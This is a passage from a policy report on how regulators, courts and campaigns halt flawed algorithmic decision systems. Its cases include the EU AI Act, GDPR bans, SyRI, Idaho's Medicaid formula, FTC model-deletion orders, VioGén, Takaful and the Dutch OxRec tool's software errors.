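The amendment put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of supervising most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office has a market surveillance authority's powers over these systems, including withdrawal and recall, and can fine a company for each day that it disobeys. It can also accept a company's promise to comply, make the promise binding and close the case. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

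No authority appears to have announced a withdrawal or recall under the Act by early December 2026. The AI Office first used its investigative powers on 29 August, when it sent model providers requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Two weeks later, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Four months is a short time for a new regime, so the absence of orders is not yet evidence that authorities are unwilling to issue them.

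### Bans on processing personal data

For most European systems that score people, data protection authorities currently have the more useful power. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers almost any software that processes information about identifiable people, whether or not it counts as AI. Under Article 58, an authority can order an organisation to change how it uses personal data, or limit that use temporarily or permanently, up to a complete ban. A scoring system cannot run without data about the people it scores, so a ban on processing stops it. The operator keeps the software, though, and may be able to restart it after dealing with the breach.

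The GDPR puts the burden of proof on organisations, which must demonstrate that they follow its principles. If an agency cannot name a legal basis for its fraud model, a data protection authority can find it in breach without measuring how often the model is wrong. Accuracy and fairness are also GDPR principles, but an authority that relies on them may need to test the model, which takes time and expertise.

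Authorities can act fast. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, with immediate effect, to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service there and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

Litigation can also leave a ban unresolved for years. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the public employment service from using an algorithm that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work, because it saw no adequate legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. Three years later a higher court set that ruling aside and sent the case back, so the courts had still not settled whether the algorithm was lawful. Police systems fall under a separate EU directive, and data protection authorities' powers over them vary between countries.

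### Courts: SyRI and Idaho's Medicaid formula

Courts can set aside the law behind a system, which regulators usually cannot do. In 2018, a coalition of Dutch civil rights groups sued the State over SyRI, its benefit-fraud system. On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's private lives. Its safeguards were too weak, and outsiders could not check how the system chose its targets. The court declared that the legislation had no binding force, which removed the basis for using SyRI anywhere in the country. The State did not appeal.

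The claimants won without seeing the risk model. They did not have to prove that it made mistakes, because once they had shown that SyRI interfered with private life, the State had to justify the interference, and its secrecy about the model made that harder. This is a big advantage for claimants, but it depends on a court willing to weigh privacy against a government's aims.

Idaho's Medicaid programme gave adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for their care. An assessor interviewed each person and entered the answers in an Excel spreadsheet, which calculated the amount. Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Stanley (2017) in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* that he had begun to hear from people whose budgets had suddenly fallen by 20 or 30%. K.W., the lead plaintiff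 in the ACLU's case, had severe epilepsy and needed trained staff around the clock. Courthouse News reported that the state had cut his budget by more than $20,000. When the lawyers asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, it replied that the formula was a trade secret.

The case began on 18 January 2012, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Within a couple of weeks, Eppink said, the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. The court later stopped the cuts while the case continued, and Boise State Public Radio (2014) reported the halt that March. A federal appeals court upheld this injunction in 2015. The injunction restored about $30 million of care a year to roughly 4,000 people, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*.

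But the formula was still in place, and the lawyers needed experts to analyze it. The state had built it from historical records but had thrown out two-thirds of them because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. The state's tests had shown differences between regions that nobody could explain. The experts also found basic statistical flaws in the formula. Eppink questioned officials under oath about how the formula turned answers into dollars, and each said someone else knew.

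On 28 March 2016, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found Idaho's formula unconstitutional. The formula produced arbitrary results for many people and so denied them due process, the right to fair treatment by the state. Unlike Arkansas, Idaho could not bring its formula back simply by giving proper public notice. The court told the state to overhaul its method, with good data and regular testing and updating.

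Getting a replacement took far longer than stopping the cuts. In a settlement submitted in September 2016, the state agreed to develop a new system with oversight from the ACLU of Idaho, participants and their families. People whose budgets the formula had cut would keep their original amounts in the meantime, according to Johnson and colleagues. Seven years later the state was still trying to keep its decision-making procedures secret, and a judge refused to allow it, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023). By 2024, twelve years after the lawsuit began, the court had appointed a special master, an outside expert who works on its behalf, to help create the new system.

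Johnson and colleagues report that the case took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time, about a year's full-time work for one lawyer, and over $40,000 in expert fees. Eppink put the cost of testing the formula at "probably $50,000". Spread over 4,000 people, the expense was tiny compared with the care the case protected. But the expert fees alone were about twice what K.W. had lost in a year, so he could hardly have brought the case by himself. A non-profit made it possible by representing everyone at once and paying before it knew whether it would win.

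### The US Federal Trade Commission: use bans and deleted models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies whose practices are unfair or deceptive. A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. The FTC generally has no such power over state agencies, so it could not have acted against the formulas in Idaho or Arkansas.

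The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) best-known order against an AI system banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years (Johnson et al.). Rite Aid had used the technology to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False alerts were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

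Rite Aid had abandoned the system in 2020, more than three years before the ban, so the ban served to keep the company from starting again for five years. The order also set conditions for any similar system it might use after that. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. It settled the case, so no court tested the evidence. A settlement saves the FTC years of litigation, but other companies learn less from it about what the law requires than they would from a judgment.

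Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any models it had built from them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a fraudster hand over the profits. An early example is the FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The order required it to delete the photos from closed accounts and the models it had developed with users' photos. If the order had covered only the photos, Everalbum could have kept the models, the most valuable thing it had made from them.

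The FTC ordered the deletion of whole models partly because removing the influence of particular photos is difficult. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, or weights, slightly after each batch of examples, and each adjustment builds on all the previous ones. One person's photos therefore slightly affect a great many weights, and there is no separate part of the model to remove.

Retraining the model without the photos is certain to remove their influence, but it can be very expensive. A developer can reduce the cost by planning ahead. Suppose it divides a million photos into 20 equal groups, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. If a customer's photos are all in one group, the developer has to retrain only one model. But if 10,000 customers are entitled to deletion, their photos will probably be in every group, and the developer has to retrain all 20. Everalbum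 was in the second situation.

Other, faster methods adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Their results are hard to check, since a model that no longer recognises a particular face may still be better at recognising faces in general because it was trained on that one. Deleting the whole model avoids this problem, but customers may still have copies, and a later model may have been trained on the deleted model's outputs. The FTC relies largely on the company's own sworn reports of compliance.

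The FTC has since become less willing to restrict AI products. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of past FTC orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate detailed fake reviews, because it now considered that the original complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation. The decision shows that an FTC order can be undone when the agency's majority changes. But the Rytr order banned a service and did not require the company to delete a model, so it is less clear how the FTC would now treat a model built from data obtained by deception, as in Everalbum's case.

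### Speed, reach and burden of proof

| Body | Speed | Reach | What it has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | At most 15 working days to comply with an Article 79 order, after an evaluation with no deadline | One country at first, then possibly the whole EU | A breach of the AI Act, or a risk despite compliance |
| Data protection authority | Immediate in urgent cases; appeals can take years | Processing of personal data by companies and public bodies | A breach of the GDPR, with the organisation responsible for showing that it complies |
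| Court | Weeks or months for an interim order, years for a final judgment | The parties, a whole class of people or everyone under a law | What the claimants can prove, though a state may have to justify limiting a right |
| FTC | Often years | Most companies across the US, but generally not state agencies | An unfair or deceptive practice, unless the company settles |

Johnson and colleagues found that halts imposed by courts and regulators took significantly longer than voluntary ones, often several years. Their cases predate the AI Act's enforcement powers, which might work faster. The 15-day limit is an improvement only if the evaluation before it is also quick, which will depend on how many technical staff the authorities can hire.

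The legal definition of AI also affects when each power applies. Idaho's formula was a spreadsheet based on past spending, and a European authority might have had to argue that it was an AI system before using the AI Act. The Idaho court did not need to decide this, because any method that cut people's care arbitrarily would have been unconstitutional. A European who is refused a benefit in early 2027 because of a biased score would probably do best to complain to the data protection authority, or to sue if the fault lies in the legislation.

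For people who are losing money or care, an interim order can matter more than the final decision. The Idaho injunction restored people's care before the court had ruled on whether the formula was constitutional. The judge did not have to choose a replacement first because the state could go on paying the old budgets. An interim order is harder to design when there is no earlier decision to return to, as with a first-time applicant for a benefit.

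## What leads organisations to abandon a deficient system, and why do some systems survive?

According to Johnson and colleagues, operators that give up a system voluntarily, as most do, seldom publish their reasons. The two main comparative studies therefore rely on reasons reconstructed largely from news reports and official documents.

### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

In 2020 Redden and colleagues searched for automated decision systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. They asked researchers and campaigners for examples and ran keyword searches. They found 61 systems, though they acknowledge they may have missed some. They then studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

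Of the 61 systems, 32 were in policing and justice, 12 in welfare and benefit fraud detection, five in child protection, four in education and three in immigration. The other five were in finance, health, border control and city management. The policing figure is high partly because 16 public bodies gave up facial recognition. In 18 cases, many of which also involved facial recognition, the authorities seem to have banned or frozen a technology before using it. Governments stopped 31 systems after they entered use, nine after a trial and three during development.

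| Reason for cancelling | Systems (out of 61) |
|---|---|
| Doubts within government about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
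| A company's decision to stop offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The counts add up to 147 because cancellations had about 2.4 causes each on average. Governments had doubts about a system's effectiveness more than twice as often as they had concerns about privacy or bias. That may partly reflect what officials are willing to say, since admitting that a tool didn't help is less embarrassing than admitting that it discriminated. Nine of the 19 cases in the legal category were bans passed by city councils, so only about ten were lawsuits or formal complaints.

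An operator can look for evidence against its own system. Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing program they were trying out, and the results contributed to their decision to drop it.

Every system in the study had been cancelled, so the table cannot show which pressures make cancellation more likely. Critical press coverage may be just as common among systems that survive. Australia's automated debt scheme and Michigan's unemployment fraud software both ran for years after reviews, news reports and legal challenges had exposed their errors.

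### Six phases from discovery to "death"

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, including some in which the algorithm survived. They chose the campaigns, 16 of them outside the US, by searching research papers and three databases of AI incidents and consulting experts. They built a timeline for each and found that the events fell into six phases, although a campaign could skip a phase or return to an earlier one.

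In the discovery phase, people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. During diagnosis, critics gather evidence by testing the system's outputs or requesting documents about its design. During dissemination, the criticism reaches a wider public. In the dialogue phase, the critics and the system's owner respond to each other, and the owner may begin with a denial. The decision is whether to repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it. "Death" covers the shutdown and its aftermath, when most owners did not revisit decisions the system had already made.

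A campaign against an AI system can succeed within days. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people worried about food and their bodies. Tessa had given her advice, such as counting calories, that can trigger an eating disorder. One of the association's vice-presidents accused her of lying, then deleted and retracted the comment. The activist's post went viral, and two days later the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

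Pittsburgh began a trial of predictive policing with Carnegie Mellon University in February 2017 without telling residents, who could first read about it 20 months later, in an October 2018 research paper. Students then filed records requests and started a petition. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the city said the trial had ended, and the council banned predictive policing that September.

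The dialogue phase can also end a campaign without solving the problem. A Zoom user complained that virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin. His complaint went viral, and the company invited him to a call. He left believing that Zoom was serious about a fix, but other users did not learn what it had promised. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who settled complaints privately were much less likely to fix or abandon the system.

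### What makes a system easier to abandon

Media coverage was often the turning point in these campaigns, and owners responded sooner when criticism was highly visible. The sample contains only well-documented cases, so the study can compare heavy coverage with light coverage but cannot show what happens to a faulty system that nobody writes about.

Outside access to a system lets critics audit it, which gives them stronger evidence than individual complaints. Many organisations that suspended the use or sale of facial recognition cited the Gender Shades audit, which measured how the accuracy of commercial products differed by gender and race. Researchers could test those products themselves, but they usually cannot test an algorithm that only a social worker can run, so they need another method. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers had home-care nurses fill in assessments for 1,200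 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect them.

A system is harder to abandon if other processes depend on it. An organisation can withdraw a stand-alone chatbot at once, but an agency that drops the formula behind thousands of care decisions needs another way to make them, as Arkansas found. Organisations also abandoned consumer products faster than systems they use on people who may not know about them. Early public notice made systems easier to abandon because critics could object before anyone relied on them.

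Whether a system survives also depends on why its owner wanted it. Some owners valued software because they thought rental agents or nurses had "too much empathy" to raise rents or cut care. An owner who bought a system to reduce spending may see the cuts that critics complain about as proof that it works.

The last factor is the law. Legislators can ban a type of system faster than claimants can win a case under older laws. Halts ordered by courts and regulators are slower than voluntary ones, but courts don't necessarily cause the delay. Critics mostly go to court after an owner has refused to stop, so these cases would probably have been slow anyway.

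The factors also overlap. Tessa was a consumer product, easy to test, separate from other systems and the subject of a viral post, so its quick end doesn't show which factor mattered most. Johnson and colleagues compared the cases by reading their histories, and 40 cases are too few to separate the factors statistically.

### Oregon's child-welfare algorithm

In Oregon, press coverage of one algorithm seems to have helped end the use of another within weeks. From 2018, the state's Department of Human Services used an algorithm called the Safety at Screening Tool when people reported suspected child abuse or neglect. It estimated the risk that a child would enter foster care or that officials would investigate the family in future. Hotline workers saw the score when they decided whether to send a social worker.

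Oregon had taken the idea for its tool from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported research showing that Allegheny's tool had, in its first years, flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" neglect investigations. On 19 May Oregon's department told its staff that it would stop using its own tool at the end of June to reduce disparities in who was investigated (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). Allegheny County officials defended their tool, calling the research "hypothetical" and saying that social workers could always override the score.

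The timing suggests that the report influenced Oregon, as does an inquiry from Ron Wyden, a US senator from the state, who contacted the department after the article to ask about racial bias. But a spokesman said that officials had long been considering a change and that the algorithm could not work with their new screening process, Structured Decision Making. He declined to explain the decision further or to describe any disparities behind it. The department also had wider problems. It was about to hire its eighth child welfare director in six years, and months earlier it had paused another algorithm, for returning foster children to their families, because of inadequate data.

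The article most likely sped up a change that the department already wanted. Oregon also had a replacement ready, which made stopping easier. Nobody outside the department can tell whether its tool was biased. The tool differed from Allegheny's in using only internal child welfare data and including a "fairness correction", and the department did not publish the "extensive analysis" that it said had led to the decision.

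### Two systems that survived: VioGén and Takaful

Spain's Interior Ministry has used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man reported for domestic violence will attack the same woman again. Police officers ask her questions, and software turns the answers into a risk level, which guides how much protection she gets. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, reports that officers keep the software's rating in 95% of assessments. The ministry has not disclosed the exact formula or its weights. Sanz Gallardo also reports, citing data published by The New York Times, that 55 women were rated at low or negligible risk before they were murdered.

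Those deaths show that a low rating can be disastrously wrong, but they don't show how well VioGén works overall. Most women in the system have a low rating, so some murders would occur in that group even if the software ranked risk quite well. A fair test would compare the rate of serious violence at each risk level and account for police protection, which should reduce violence among the women with the highest ratings.

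The ministry chose to repair the system. In January 2025 it introduced VioGén 2, which drops the "no risk" category and requires officers to enter more detail about each woman. The ministry called this a scheduled update (Spain in English, *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence*, 2025), while Sanz Gallardo attributes it to years of criticism. More detail could improve the predictions, but removing a category mainly changes the label unless women now rated "low" instead of "no risk" also get more protection.

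VioGén is still in use, and criticism of it continues. In early December 2026 it covered 106,553 active cases, of which 89,479 (84%) were rated low, 16,115 medium, 937 high and 22 extreme, according to Región Digital's *Extremadura registra 3.046 casos activos por violencia de género* (2026). Elia's *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (2026) reports that 13 of the 47 women killed by partners or former partners by late November 2026 had already filed a complaint, and that eight had a restraining order in force. Elia notes that judges, not VioGén, issue those orders, and that protection can fail at any stage.

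VioGén has probably survived largely because the authorities depend on it. Telecinco's *El Ministerio del Interior detecta 104.666 casos activos de víctimas* (2026) describes how it connects the police with courts, social services and prisons. If the ministry switched it off, police would need another way to decide which of 100,000 women to protect most closely, and a bad one could lead to deaths.

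Jordan's Takaful programme, which pays cash to poor families, has survived a more fundamental objection. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, launched it in 2019 with World Bank money. After a basic eligibility check, an algorithm ranks the remaining families by economic vulnerability to decide who gets help. Human Rights Watch's *Jordan* (2023) reported that many people received nothing because their hardships did not fit the algorithm's model of poverty. The group also found that the financial data were unreliable, a problem that better records could partly fix. But it rejected the ranking itself because it pits households against each other, and it called on Jordan to move towards universal social protection, which changing the formula cannot achieve.

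Jordan changed the formula anyway. By October 2022, after complaints that the results were arbitrary and confusing, the Fund had stopped using the algorithm to set how much each family received, but it still used the algorithm to help decide who qualified. Human Rights Watch said it had been told that the government and the World Bank would release a revised formula in July 2023, according to WTOP's *Rights group* (2023).

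In 2024 Jordan's government approved a plan to use the national registry behind the programme for five more services, including health insurance and help for disabled people (World Bank, *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program*, 2024). The Fund was still paying monthly cash assistance in 2025, according to ERF's *Does Social Protection in Jordan Ensure Coverage for Vulnerable Groups?* (2026). A new social registry missed a deadline at the end of 2025 and was then due by June 2026 (Ammon News, *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*). Automated targeting has therefore survived the campaign against it, but it is unclear how closely today's formula resembles the one that Human Rights Watch studied.

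### How abandoned systems return

A system can also survive after some of its users abandon it. PredPol made software that predicted where crimes would happen, and dozens of US police departments used it. After Palo Alto and some other cities dropped it, public records showed that PredPol still had contracts with dozens of others, many of them previously undisclosed. When Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company changed its name to Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues reported the following year that SoundThinking still maintained versions of the predictive software.

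A city that cancels a contract protects its own residents, but it has no power over the vendor's other customers. If the vendor has no duty to tell them why the city left, they may keep buying a product that another police force has rejected. Johnson and colleagues counted a system as abandoned if at least one place had given it up, so the 24 abandoned systems out of 40, which include PredPol, may still be in use elsewhere.

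Organisations may often return to systems they have abandoned. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found cases in an incident database that looked like abandonments until they checked what happened next. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis but kept the rest of the product. Several AI practitioners in the same study expected their organisations to revisit dropped projects, for instance once staff had more time.

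### What share of findings ends in a halt?

The two main studies cannot answer this question because both relied on publicised cases. Suppose auditors find 200 systems deficient and operators halt 40 of them, or 20%. Halts are more newsworthy, so journalists report 20 of the 40 halts but only 20 of the other 160 cases. A researcher working from news reports would find 40 cases and conclude that operators halted half of the deficient systems.

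The error could also go the other way. If most operators drop their systems quietly, journalists might report four of the 40 halts and 36 of the long public disputes over systems that stayed in use. The same researcher would then calculate a rate of 10%. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to what actually happens.

Research from 2025 and 2026 describes this problem better but doesn't solve it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, one of the sources that Johnson and colleagues had searched. The database relies on media reports, which are almost all in English and tend to cover surprising or controversial events. A handful of contributors have submitted hundreds of reports each. The database's editors began tagging public responses in 2023 but had tagged them for only 48 incidents, and 97% of the tagged reports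 did not meet the database's own definition of an official response by the developer or operator. A missing response in the database is therefore weak evidence that an operator did nothing.

Chappidi and Singh used a larger database, the AIAAIC Repository, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched its notes on how organisations had responded for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", and checked each of the 143 results. They kept the 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system, 77 of them after deployment. These 91 cases make up just over 4% of the entries. This percentage does not measure how often a finding of deficiency leads to a halt, because many entries record a public controversy without any formal finding, and the search could miss an abandonment that nobody had added to the notes.

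The researchers also surveyed 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI, which uncovered 17 cases that never made the news. Twelve were abandoned projects, and respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned the other five. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 database cases but only three of the survey cases. Technical and data problems affected 14 of the 17, and shortages of money, time or expertise affected nine. The survey was small, its respondents were volunteers and many of the projects had never been deployed, so it is weak evidence about public systems already in use. But it suggests that studies based on public controversies overstate how often ethical concerns lead organisations to abandon AI systems.

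An organisation's public explanation may be incomplete. Stanford University withdrew its language model Alpaca after critics warned that it could spread misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running.

For a better estimate, researchers could take every adverse report that one audit office published over several years and check what had happened to each system after, say, two years, whether or not the press had covered it. Comparing countries would be harder. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, analysis across many incidents needs common categories and a common reporting system, and such work is still at an early stage.

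## How did three recent investigations of public systems end?

Official findings and press reports cover three recent cases from the first warning to the halt: a Dutch tool that predicts reoffending, a Swedish model that selected benefit claims for investigation, and Australian software that cancelled jobseekers' payments. Inspectors, journalists and lawyers had criticised these systems, but in each case the operator itself decided to stop.

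### The Netherlands: OxRec

OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool) estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime within one or two years. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed it, and the Dutch probation service, made up of three organisations, began using it in April 2018, according to the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*. A probation officer answers 13 questions about matters such as the person's age, previous violence, work, income and drug use. Each answer raises or lowers a score. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and drug abuse adds 0.4117. A formula turns the total into a percentage, which the software labels. For reoffending of any kind, less than 30% is low, 30 to 49% is medium and 50% or more is high.

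The percentage and the label go into the officer's report to the prosecutor and the judge. Such reports affect decisions on pre-trial detention, as officials acknowledge in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026). Officers can depart from OxRec if they give reasons. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that in 2023 and 2024 the service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year, and that the officer's final judgement matched its label in 78% of cases. Officers might often have reached the same view without it. But they were told in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said OxRec could sway them when they were in doubt.

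Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, gave the first public warning in June 2020. He argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in some neighbourhoods. In answers to parliament that August, the minister responsible maintained that the score reflected a suspect's socio-economic status, not ethnicity (Dekker, 2020). This did not address Van Dijck's point that socio-economic status can stand in for ethnicity. The probation service decided that OxRec did not discriminate, and for five years it took no steps to measure or reduce any discrimination.

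The inspectors examined OxRec between January and October 2025 and found three errors in the software, all present since 2018:

- Programmers had swapped two formulas, so the software used the one for prisoners on people who had not been in prison, and the other way round. This made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
- The software gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when it estimated general reoffending, which made the risk look lower than it should.
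- It classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had never been there.

The last error had no effect while the formulas were swapped. The software put short-term prisoners in the wrong group, but because of the swap, that group used the formula meant for them. Correcting only the swap would therefore have made their estimates wrong. This is a good reason to test the whole program after a repair, not just the part that changed.

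The Dutch version of OxRec also treated everyone as free of serious mental illness, because the Dutch data that Oxford used to test the tool did not record conditions such as psychosis. People who did have such an illness received risk estimates that were too low.

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors ran every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million, through both the intended version of OxRec and the one in use. For general reoffending, the risk label was too low in 14.4% of the sets and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, it was too low in 4.2% and too high in 1.7%. The errors could therefore harm the public as well as suspects and offenders.

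Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan, vaak te* (2026) reported that the estimated risk was wrong in about a quarter of the service's recommendations, and the inspectorate's press release used a similar figure. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the inspectors compared OxRec's labels but did not study how the labels affected recommendations. The simulation also counted every set of answers once, although some sets describe thousands of real suspects and others none, so the share of real people with a wrong label could be higher or lower than 21%.

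The intended version also used migration background. The probation service left this out because the constitution forbids direct discrimination by ethnicity. Instead, it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners who had one. Part of the 21% therefore comes from a deliberate and defensible choice, and correcting the software would not remove that part.

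### An unsuitable reference population

The Swedish figure was there because Oxford had derived OxRec's weights from the records of 37,100 people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service also used the tool on people who had never been in prison, including unconvicted suspects. Before the launch, Oxford tested it on 15,401 Dutch people and found it greatly overestimated their risk. The developers then multiplied all the estimates by a constant to lower the average to the observed rate.

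Shrinking all the estimates by the same proportion made them right on average, but it could not improve the ranking, because anyone OxRec had wrongly placed above someone else stayed there. OxRec scored 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands on the measure used earlier for the sepsis model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Definitions also differed for 11 of the 13 questions. In the Swedish data, a person counted as having a job if they were paid for at least four hours' work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. The service could have produced new weights for all 13 questions by retraining the model on the Dutch cases it had collected since 2018, but it never did.

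The inspectors assessed discrimination using the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which regards neighbourhood scores and income as probable stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency may use them only under strict conditions, including showing that they substantially improve predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The probation service had never compared OxRec's accuracy with and without them. It had argued in 2020 that the neighbourhood score changed estimates by only 0 to 2% on average, but a factor with so little effect is unlikely to improve predictions much. The inspectors concluded that OxRec's use of the two factors was prohibited.

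The government has been more cautious. Van Bruggen (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en*, answered a member of parliament who feared that the service would discard proven risk factors. The state secretary agreed that ignoring them could make estimates less realistic, and said the service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions. Comparing OxRec's accuracy with and without the two factors would help to settle whether to keep them. If accuracy barely changed without them, there would be no case for keeping them. If it fell noticeably, the service would still have to show that the accuracy they add justifies the unequal treatment.

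### Seven months from the private warning to the pause

In July 2025, the inspectors told the boards of the three probation organisations about their first findings. They later recommended that the service correct the software errors as soon as possible, or temporarily halt OxRec if it could not correct them quickly. They had not studied the consequences of a halt, which the service had told them would be very damaging.

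The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the inspectors' report became public. Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, explained that a pause would affect the daily work of many officers, who first needed new working arrangements. At the usual rate, the service would have used OxRec roughly 25,000 more times between July and the pause. The repair will have made the later estimates more accurate, but they still came from a model with outdated weights and disputed factors.

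More than five and a half years passed between the 2020 warning and the pause. But Van Dijck's warning was about discrimination, and nobody outside the service could have spotted the swapped formulas from the published research, because it gave the formulas correctly. If the service had checked real estimates in response to his complaint, it might also have found the software errors.

Officers still assess the risk of reoffending, for example by using a questionnaire about nine areas of a person's life, such as housing, debt and addiction, and then having a colleague check the result. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) describes this as a way to safeguard quality. That is hard to reconcile with the training podcast's claim that officers' unaided judgement is no better than a coin toss.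 If the claim were true, the service would have replaced a weak tool with a useless one. The podcast probably exaggerated, but a trial on old cases could show how good the replacement is. The probation service kept using its three tools for sex offenders, including the two that nobody has validated on a Dutch population.

Members of parliament also asked about past cases, including how many violent offenders had been released early because of the errors. Van Bruggen replied that it was impossible to establish whether officers would have given different advice, let alone whether a court would have decided differently, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement afterwards. The state secretary also knew of no case in which an algorithm's estimate had demonstrably led to a heavier punishment. This is weak evidence that no such cases occurred, because the inspectors had not looked at individual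 cases.

A more limited check may still be possible if the answers to the 13 questions are still on file. A programmer could recalculate each estimate and list the people whose label changes, and officers could then look again at those who are still in prison or under supervision. This would identify the cases in which a wrong label could have mattered, though it would not prove what a judge would have decided. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that cited OxRec, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

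The probation service intends to use OxRec again once it has made all the improvements, including a full check of the software. This condition does not include a minimum level of accuracy. By 16 February, the three probation organisations had changed OxRec's status from "in use" to "in development" in its Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, which also mentions that a new Dutch validation is in progress. The inspectors planned to check progress every six months, and the government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. No restart appears to have been announced by early December.

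### Sweden: a fraud-risk model for parental benefit

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) pays a temporary benefit to parents who miss work to look after a sick child. It used a machine-learning model to choose which claims its staff should investigate for fraud or error. The model did not refuse claims itself.

The first official warning came in 2018, when the inspectorate that oversees Swedish social insurance concluded that the model, as then designed, did not treat people equally. The agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model. In November 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of people the agency had investigated in 2017. They found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

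Unequal selection does not by itself prove that a model is unfair, because one group may make more wrongful claims than another. It helps to compare only the honest claimants in each group. Suppose two groups of parents each make 10,000 claims, and 500 of each group's claims are wrongful. The model selects 300 honest parents from the first group and 100 from the second. An honest parent in the first group is then three times as likely to be investigated, although wrongful claims are equally common in both groups. To make this comparison, researchers also need to know how many of the claims the model did not select were wrongful. An agency can find out by investigating a random sample, but an outsider cannot.

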